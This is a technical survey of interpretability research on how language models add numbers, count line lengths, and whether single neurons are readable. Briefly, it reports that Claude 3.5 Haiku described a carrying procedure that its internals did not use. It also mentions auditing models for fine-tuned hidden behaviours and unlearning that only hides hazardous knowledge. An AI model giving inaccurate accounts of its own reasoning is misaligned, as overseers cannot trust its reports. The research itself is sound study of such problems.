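In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave each model short problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number was a single token, and used activation patching to find which parts of the model affected the answer. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last token, where the MLPs in the second half of the network then did most of the computation. In Llama3-8B, a probe could not read the answer at the last token before layer 16 of 32.

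When the researchers kept only this circuit and replaced all other activations with their averages, it retained 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLPs were enough.

Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One neuron in layer 24 was active on subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded to an even first number, or to a result that leaves a particular remainder when divided by a given number. No single rule produces the answer, but several together can. Suppose that for 36 + 59, one rule adds 1 to the logit of every number from 90 to 99, another adds 1 to every odd number, and a third adds 1 to every multiple of 5. Only 95 gets all three points. Nikankin and colleagues called this mechanism a *bag of heuristics*.

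An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. A match required a 60% overlap between the problems that activated the neuron and those the rule covered. To test the labels, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other problems. Switching off neurons from several applicable rules at once reduced accuracy far more. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen rule neurons had much less effect.

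The rules explained the model's mistakes less well. The problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit. Across Pythia's public training checkpoints, the final set of rules built up gradually, without the sudden switch seen in grokking. The researchers found no sign that these rules had replaced an earlier, different method.

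### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums. A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for different numbers showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The activations also had a component that rose steadily with the number. The researchers combined these, along with a wave of period 100, into one formula for the activation at a number $a$:

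$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

where the matrix $C$ turns nine numbers into a vector in the residual stream. With only one period, this curve is an ordinary helix. If the period is 10, counting upwards goes round once every ten steps while climbing, so 36 and 46 are at the same angle but at different heights.

To check that GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers replaced the activation for the first number in a sum with the activation for a different number, and measured how much this raised the logit of the new correct answer. The largest increase was 8.34 with the real activation, 7.21 (86% as much) with the helix formula's approximation, 6.13 with an approximation that used the nine directions of greatest variation, and 3.09 with a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful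 effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix approximation did worse than the nine-direction one, which suggests that number representations have further structure.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as in the Clock. In the sum 36 + 59, for example, the circle of period 10 has steps of 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle of period 100, each step is 3.6°, and the angles 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the position of 95. The second circle identifies 95 by itself, but neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so the other circles help distinguish them, as in modular addition.

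In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to get 80% of the problems right. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

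This account still lacks its central step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that MLPs 14 to 18 use the trigonometric identities for sums of angles, but they could not isolate that calculation. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, possibly because Llama's MLPs have a different design.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

The third account is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. It uses *attribution graphs*, diagrams that show how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in five steps.

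**1. Replace the MLPs.** Sparse autoencoders break up activations, but an MLP then mixes the resulting features in a nonlinear way that is hard to trace. A *transcoder* avoids this by reading an MLP's input and predicting its output, using a small number of active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had shown on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that transcoder features were at least about as interpretable as those of SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

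$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ is the feature activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

**2. Add error terms.** In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the version with transcoders chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases. To correct the replacement for a given prompt, the researchers add whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer and position as an *error node*. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model computed. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the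 same output as the original on that prompt.

**3. Compute the influences.** With these quantities fixed, each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier nodes. A contribution is the earlier node's activation times the weight of its connection to the feature. Suppose a feature for sums ending in 5 receives 3 from an earlier feature (an activation of 2 times a weight of 1.5) and 0.4 from an error node. Its total input is 3.4, so it is active if its threshold is 1.

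**4. Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers estimate each node's total influence on the output by following every path and multiplying the shares along it. If a feature supplies 40% of the input to a second feature, which supplies half the input to the output, the first feature's influence along that path is 20%. A graph with only the most influential nodes is typically ten times smaller and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

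**5. Testing on the original model.** The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in Haiku itself, often by reversing the sign of their activations, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Two paths to 95

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains an approximate path and an exact one. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of last digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Later features combine the two results into 95.

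The features for pairs of digits work like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers separately adds a contribution $g(a)$ from the first to a contribution $h(b)$ from the second. Suppose it is active, meaning that its total is positive, for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Rearranging the four contributions gives

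$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)].$$

The left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive too, which means the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. A feature that detects this sum has to build on features for narrower combinations.

Suppressing the features for either last digit weakened the rest of the exact path but left the approximate one mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate features had the opposite effect. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91. The separation between the paths is well supported, but the graph does not reliably predict exact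 answers.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it got 95. It described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for the answer 95 showed the same features as before and no such procedure. According to the researchers, the two differ because Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions.

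The digit-pair feature was also active outside arithmetic problems. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a measurement had begun at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the publication year, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature performs a reusable operation, because it had the same effect where nobody had asked for a sum.

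### Whether the three accounts conflict

The percentages in these studies measure different things.

| Account | Models | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rules | Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Keep the circuit, average out the rest | 96% of performance |
| | | Match important neurons to rules | 91% matched |
| Helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Replace a number's activation with the formula (GPT-J) | 86% of the real activation's effect |
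| | | Replace neuron inputs with waves (GPT-J) | about 75% of performance |
| Two paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress groups of features for 36 + 59 | mostly as predicted, no overall share |

The 96% shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the right components, but it does not depend on how they labelled the neurons. The 75% comes from a harder test of understanding, because a formula had to replace part of the model. The Haiku study has no comparable figure. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explained, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

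The first two accounts both covered GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models cannot explain their disagreement. Much of the disagreement is only apparent, because a threshold can turn a wave into a narrow rule. For example, a neuron's input might follow a wave of period 10, with a peak of 1 at sums ending in 5. At sums ending in 4 or 6, the input is $\cos 36^\circ \approx 0.81$, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.9 is active only when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would record a rule about last digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would record a wave.

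Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as only part of the mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues found features for numbers beginning with 9 or with 95 that waves do not describe well. The accounts also differ over the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. MLPs 14 to 18 of GPT-J might multiply sines and cosines, or they might look up pairs of digits as Haiku does. The helix describes this step's inputs and outputs, so it is compatible with either method.

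### Counting characters to break a line

In one other case, researchers have shown that separate features and a curve describe the same mechanism. Much of the text that models learn from, such as old emails and court rulings, has lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to work out from tokens alone how many characters the line has so far, how wide the lines are and whether the next word fits. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose they wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

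An attribution graph gave the researchers their first outline. It contained features for the line width, the characters remaining, and the position in the line. One position feature, for example, was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Ten position features covered the whole line. Usually two of them were active at a time, and their strengths rose and fell smoothly, which made the researchers suspect a continuous curve. They averaged the activations for each of the 150 possible character counts and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. The ten features corresponded to different places along this curve.

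The model stores the count along a curve, although a linear probe had predicted the count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The curve keeps nearby counts easier to tell apart than a straight line would. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate them even better but would take up 150 dimensions.

The geometry also makes the comparison with the line width easier to describe. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the width, so that the two line up when a particular number of characters remains. In a simplified version with both quantities on a circle, let each character correspond to an angle $\omega$. If the count is $c$, the width is $k$ and a head rotates by $d$ characters, the match between them is

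$$\cos(\omega(k-c-d)),$$

which is largest when exactly $d$ characters remain. Several heads with different rotations together give a precise estimate. The model then represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. With 42 of 50 characters used, for example, an eight-letter word does not fit, because it needs a ninth character for the space.

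Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average for another count, which changed where Haiku broke the line. Removing that part had a large effect only on line-break predictions. They also used their knowledge of the mechanism to design character sequences that disrupted the heads involved and distorted the model's count.

The researchers describe the many small features and connections in an attribution graph as a "complexity tax", which a geometric description can reduce. But they needed the features to find the geometry. Their earlier attempts at patching and probing without a graph made little progress, because they were training probes for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. A geometric description also requires a measurable variable, such as a count. It is much less clear what curve to look for with harmful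 intent or a gap in employment.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) replicated the work in open models using the same approach. It also found SAE features for particular positions in a line, but their automatic labels often didn't describe their role in counting.

### Whether narrow rules amount to an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. Their conclusion about memorisation is convincing. Llama3-8B has a single token for every number up to 1,000, and there are about half a million sums within that range. A list of answers would need an entry for each sum, whereas the circuit has about 3,200 important neurons for addition.

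The first half depends on what counts as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the rules with the column addition that children learn, but column addition also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums. Adding up the contributions of many rules and choosing the highest-scoring number is also an algorithm, in the sense of a sequence of defined operations, even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Someone who knew every rule and its strength could follow this procedure to predict the model's answer to a new sum.

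Nobody has yet written down such a set and shown that it reproduces a language model's answers. Nikankin and colleagues tested their labels mainly by removing neurons, which shows that the neurons matter but not that the labels fully describe them. The neurons also did not respond to some problems that their rules should have covered.

The Haiku graph suggests a much shorter algorithm, which estimates the sum, works out its last digit exactly, and chooses the number nearest the estimate that ends in that digit. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the candidates are 85 and 95, so the algorithm chooses 95. This always works if the estimate is off by less than 5, and a worse estimate should produce an error that is a multiple of ten. The helix leads to a similar prediction, because if all four circles counted equally, the correct answer would score 4, numbers ten away 3.81, and numbers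 one away 1.12.

But the short algorithm wrongly predicts the result of one of the researchers' own experiments. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last digit of the answer became 8. The algorithm would then give 88, the number ending in 8 that is nearest to 92, but Haiku answered 98. Ameisen and colleagues say that other signals about the size of the sum had preserved the 9 in the tens place. The short algorithm therefore doesn't quite describe how Haiku adds, and a version that included all these signals would look much more like a bag of heuristics, or what Ameisen and colleagues call a graph of heuristics.

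### Prompts that the graphs do not explain

Addition is among the best cases for attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Feature labels are also more reliable for addition, because the researchers could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums. When they had worked only from samples of ordinary text, they thought the feature for 6 plus 9 detected any sum ending in 5.

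Error nodes can hide the important part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" influenced the prediction but not why the model attended to it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option but didn't explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Such a graph would show very little of GPT-2's method for choosing between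 Mary and John, because most of the known circuit directs attention to the right name. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these interactions to the graphs.

### Matching outputs by a different mechanism

A transcoder can also predict an MLP's output correctly while computing it differently. Olah (2025) demonstrated this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* using a layer that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. Two neurons per number are enough, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder trained on varied data learned exactly this solution.

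Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was a single list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this list and produced the whole output for it. The original layer had no such feature. The sparsity penalty favoured this shortcut because it needs only one active feature, while the true mechanism needs three. Anyone who read the transcoder as a description of the layer would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorised the list.

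Small changes to the input reveal the difference. In the original layer, increasing the first number changes only the first output, but in the transcoder it also changes the second and third. Olah added a penalty for such differences during training, and the memorised feature disappeared. It is unclear how well this would work in language models. Olah expects that matching the original model's responses perfectly would be undesirable there, because superposition would make some of them side effects of overlapping features.

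Cross-layer transcoders have an additional problem because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found that, in a toy model of logical operations, they could rewrite a calculation of several steps as a sum of single steps, and that common sparsity penalties encouraged this. It also found early evidence in real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes suggested sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. In a possible earlier example from Ameisen and colleagues, ordinary transcoders applied to a prompt about Copenhagen showed a chain of seven steps that the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer.

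Interventions on the original model provide some protection against accepting a false mechanism, because it should eventually lead to a false prediction. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influenced another correlated at 0.72 with the effects of removing features from the model. One layer after a disturbance, the replacement model responded much as the original did, but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers. Predictions about a long chain of steps are therefore less trustworthy than those about a single connection.

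### From one prompt to every prompt

An attribution graph for 36 + 59 does not directly show how the model adds 47 + 28. An algorithm for addition has to cover both, so it is natural to look for it in the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. The direct weight between two features is the dot product of the direction that one writes to the residual stream and the direction that the other reads from it. This method worked fairly well for addition in Haiku. Features for 6 plus 9 and for 7 plus 8 both connected to features for numbers ending in 5, as they should. But the researchers had looked only at features that were active on sums.

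Many of the weights across a whole model are misleading, because superposition can give a feature a large weight to an unrelated one. In the plane with five feature directions, for example, neighbours have a weight of 0.31 to each other even if they are never active together. Researchers call such connections *interference weights* if they are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. According to *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), Anthropic's team studied single prompts mainly to avoid these weights.

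In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured these weights in a trained single-layer transformer. The model's 2.9 million parameters expanded into about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favoured "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected the prediction, the prediction got worse.

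The researchers scored weights in two ways. A weight's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its *helpfulness* is how much worse the predictions become without it. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07.

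That still left tens of millions of weights to interpret in a very small model. A better way of finding interference would not help much either, because nearly half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem is the units used to describe the model. If the model first sorts tokens into languages or parts of speech, for example, a description in terms of those groups might need far fewer connections than one that treats every token separately.

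## Reading single neurons in Llama and Qwen

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both describe a model in terms of features from a second network. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the second network may be unnecessary, because people can interpret the MLP neurons of modern language models directly. If so, researchers could look for algorithms in the original network instead of in an imitation of it.

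### Why researchers gave up on neurons

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three observations that led researchers to stop interpreting single neurons. The same neuron was often active on unrelated inputs, which most researchers attributed to superposition. Layers seemed to use different coordinates, so a direction that meant one thing in layer 10 might mean something else in layer 20. Recalling a single fact also seemed to involve many neurons.

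Early ratings were also discouraging. Cammarata recounts that in 2023 Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The neurons in Llama and Qwen are slightly more complicated than the simple kind with a ReLU. Each has two sets of input weights, $g$ and $u$, and multiplies their results:

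$$a = \text{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h), \qquad \text{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The first factor is a gate. If $g\cdot h = 3$, it is about 2.86, so the neuron's activation $a$ is 5.7 when $u\cdot h = 2$ and −5.7 when $u\cdot h = -2$. If $g\cdot h = -3$, the gate is nearly closed, and the same two values of $u\cdot h$ give −0.28 and 0.28. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed direction. The sign of $a$ determines whether this pushes the stream along $w$ or in the opposite direction, so each sign can serve a different function. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's *poles*.

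### Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B

In an October 2026 essay offered as a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

The essay attributes most apparent mixtures to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron's role expands during training, with each new role extending an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it responded to two unrelated things. Cammarata now interprets the Inception v1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars as a detector for a V shape that both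 share.

This explanation and superposition imply different things about small networks. Under superposition, a network packs unrelated things together when it runs out of neurons, so shrinking it should produce more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained improved versions of the image model Inception v1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had coarser neurons instead. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car where a large one had several for specific cars. This is better evidence than a reinterpretation of old examples, though it comes from image models.

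The percentages for Qwen are much less certain. They come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic* is also weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines, so whether it has one job or several related ones depends on the activation threshold. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of neurons in the most closely examined sets were free of arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small.

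"Related" is also a loose standard, because people can find a connection between almost any two things once they have seen both. A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts when the neuron will be active on texts the description's author has not seen.

The essay attracted wide attention and some sharp criticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that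 some people had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be right, because researchers could have a good label for 90% of a model's neurons and still understand almost nothing about how those neurons work together.

### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

These reactions came before the main quantitative evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in the result. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. In November 2026, Goodfire published a companion study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a *mixture-of-experts*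 model, in which each MLP consists of many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The researchers first tested how many activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero for each token. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for instance, would rise to 2.058, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

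They then grouped each neuron's activations by which earlier neurons had caused them and which later neurons used the result, and called each group a *mode*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. It is hard to judge whether these two modes are related, since the words are spelled similarly and Colorado has tornadoes.

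Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- **Detection.** A language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A language model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token where it was strongly active. Putting these estimates into the network in place of the real activations recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that such a replacement could recover.
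- **Writing new text.** The descriptions made it possible to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison because someone given the description "Colorado" could tell passages about Colorado from random ones without knowing whether the neuron is also active on Utah. The simulation test is more demanding because it requires a number for each token, but it covers only strong activations and leaves about a quarter of the recoverable damage unexplained. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

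testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire had used. Safety researchers want to understand models partly to anticipate what they will do in unfamiliar situations, so a description that works on ordinary text may not be enough. The post suggests testing the descriptions on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish and on jailbreaks. Unfamiliar texts could expose the kind of error that "coffin" exposed in the label of a coffee entry.

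### How many neurons a model needs

The figure of 92.2% makes the model sound simpler than it is. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, using the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many. The number of neurons needed also rose with model size in the other three families of models without separate experts.

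| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's 7.8% figure excludes the expert that processes every token, which its test left untouched. Including that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit.

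The router may partly explain why the neurons look so clear. If an expert receives only computer code, its neurons will look specialised in code because they never process anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, which means that much of the selectivity came from the sorting. This may not be true of the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends less on what the token is.

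Individual neurons may still have clear jobs, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But even if they do, nobody can follow 286,000 neurons at once, however good their descriptions are, so an explanation of a large model has to leave most of them out or summarise what they do together.

### The Jacobian lens

Shone and Dunlap, in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied mainly what a neuron adds to the residual stream, rather than what activates it. To express a neuron's direction $w$ in words, they used the *Jacobian lens*. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced this method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

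A simpler method would convert $w$ directly into logits, as the model does with the final residual stream. But this would ignore everything that later layers do with $w$. The Jacobian lens includes their average effect. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) gives the construction:

1. Choose a text, a layer $\ell$ and a token $t$. Measure how small changes to the residual stream there would change the final residual stream at $t$ or at a later token $t'$. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian.
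2. Average the matrices over many texts and all pairs of tokens with $t \le t'$.
3. Multiply $w$ by the average matrix and convert the result into logits.

If $h_\ell^{(t)}$ is the residual stream at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, $L$ is the last layer, and $e_v$ is the direction that the model uses to calculate the logit of token $v$, then

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_L^{(t')}}{\partial h_\ell^{(t)}}, \qquad \text{score}(v) = e_v \cdot J_\ell\, w.$$

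The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the neuron tends to promote.

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, the logit of "John" is the second number, and a neuron adds $w = (1, 0)$. Converting $w$ directly into logits gives "John" a score of 0. But suppose that in one text, later layers add twice the first number to the second, while in another text they do not. The two Jacobians and their average are

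$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The lens therefore gives "John" a score of 1. It identifies a connection that the direct method missed, although the neuron's real effect was 2 in one text and 0 in the other.

Averaging also causes practical problems. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions have very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) explains that the lens also has only one direction per vocabulary token, so it is less suited to a concept such as "gap in employment" that has no token of its own. *A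 Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, calls the lens useful but limited in practice, and recommends it for generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour.

### Judging neurons by what they write

Shone and Dunlap used this lens to answer all three old objections. They also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

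A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates this neuron did not mention John. The neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, so it adds its output weight vector $w$ with the sign flipped, and reading only $w$ would give the opposite of its effect.

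This neuron responds to a mixture of software and scripture, but its output has one simple function. Because a neuron can fail one of these tests, on inputs or on output, and pass the other, the 1% figure does not independently confirm Cammarata's 90%.

The right test depends on the question. Suppose a neuron in the employer's model promotes "No" both for applicants with a gap in employment and for applicants without a licence. The neuron counts as clean because it writes a single concept. But to learn which of the two reasons led to a rejection, the employer must look at what activated the neuron.

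In response to the second objection, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons in different layers more easily than they had thought.

The third objection was partly right. Researchers usually do have to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is spread out but still interpretable. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.5 to the logit of "John", which leads the next-best answer by 3. Switching off five reduces the lead to 0.5, so the model still answers "John", but switching off seven makes it answer something else. Switching off any one neuron would make it seem unimportant, much as removing GPT-2's Name Movers made them seem unimportant before researchers found the backup heads.

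Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They selected neurons using descriptions, the texts that activated each neuron most and the lens, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had fine-tuned into models.

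One of Shone and Dunlap's case studies illustrates what an output-based description can add. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Questioning the model alone may not reveal the difference, because it gives wrong answers either way.

### Other ways to choose the units

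Neurons may still be the wrong units for some networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the early image model AlexNet. The principal components gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations because the network had spread its representations over many neurons. AlexNet is much older than Llama and Qwen, and Cammarata blames such results on old architectures, but the study shows that not all neural networks have readable neurons.

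*Parameter decomposition* divides a model's weights instead of its activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that only a few are needed for any one input. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

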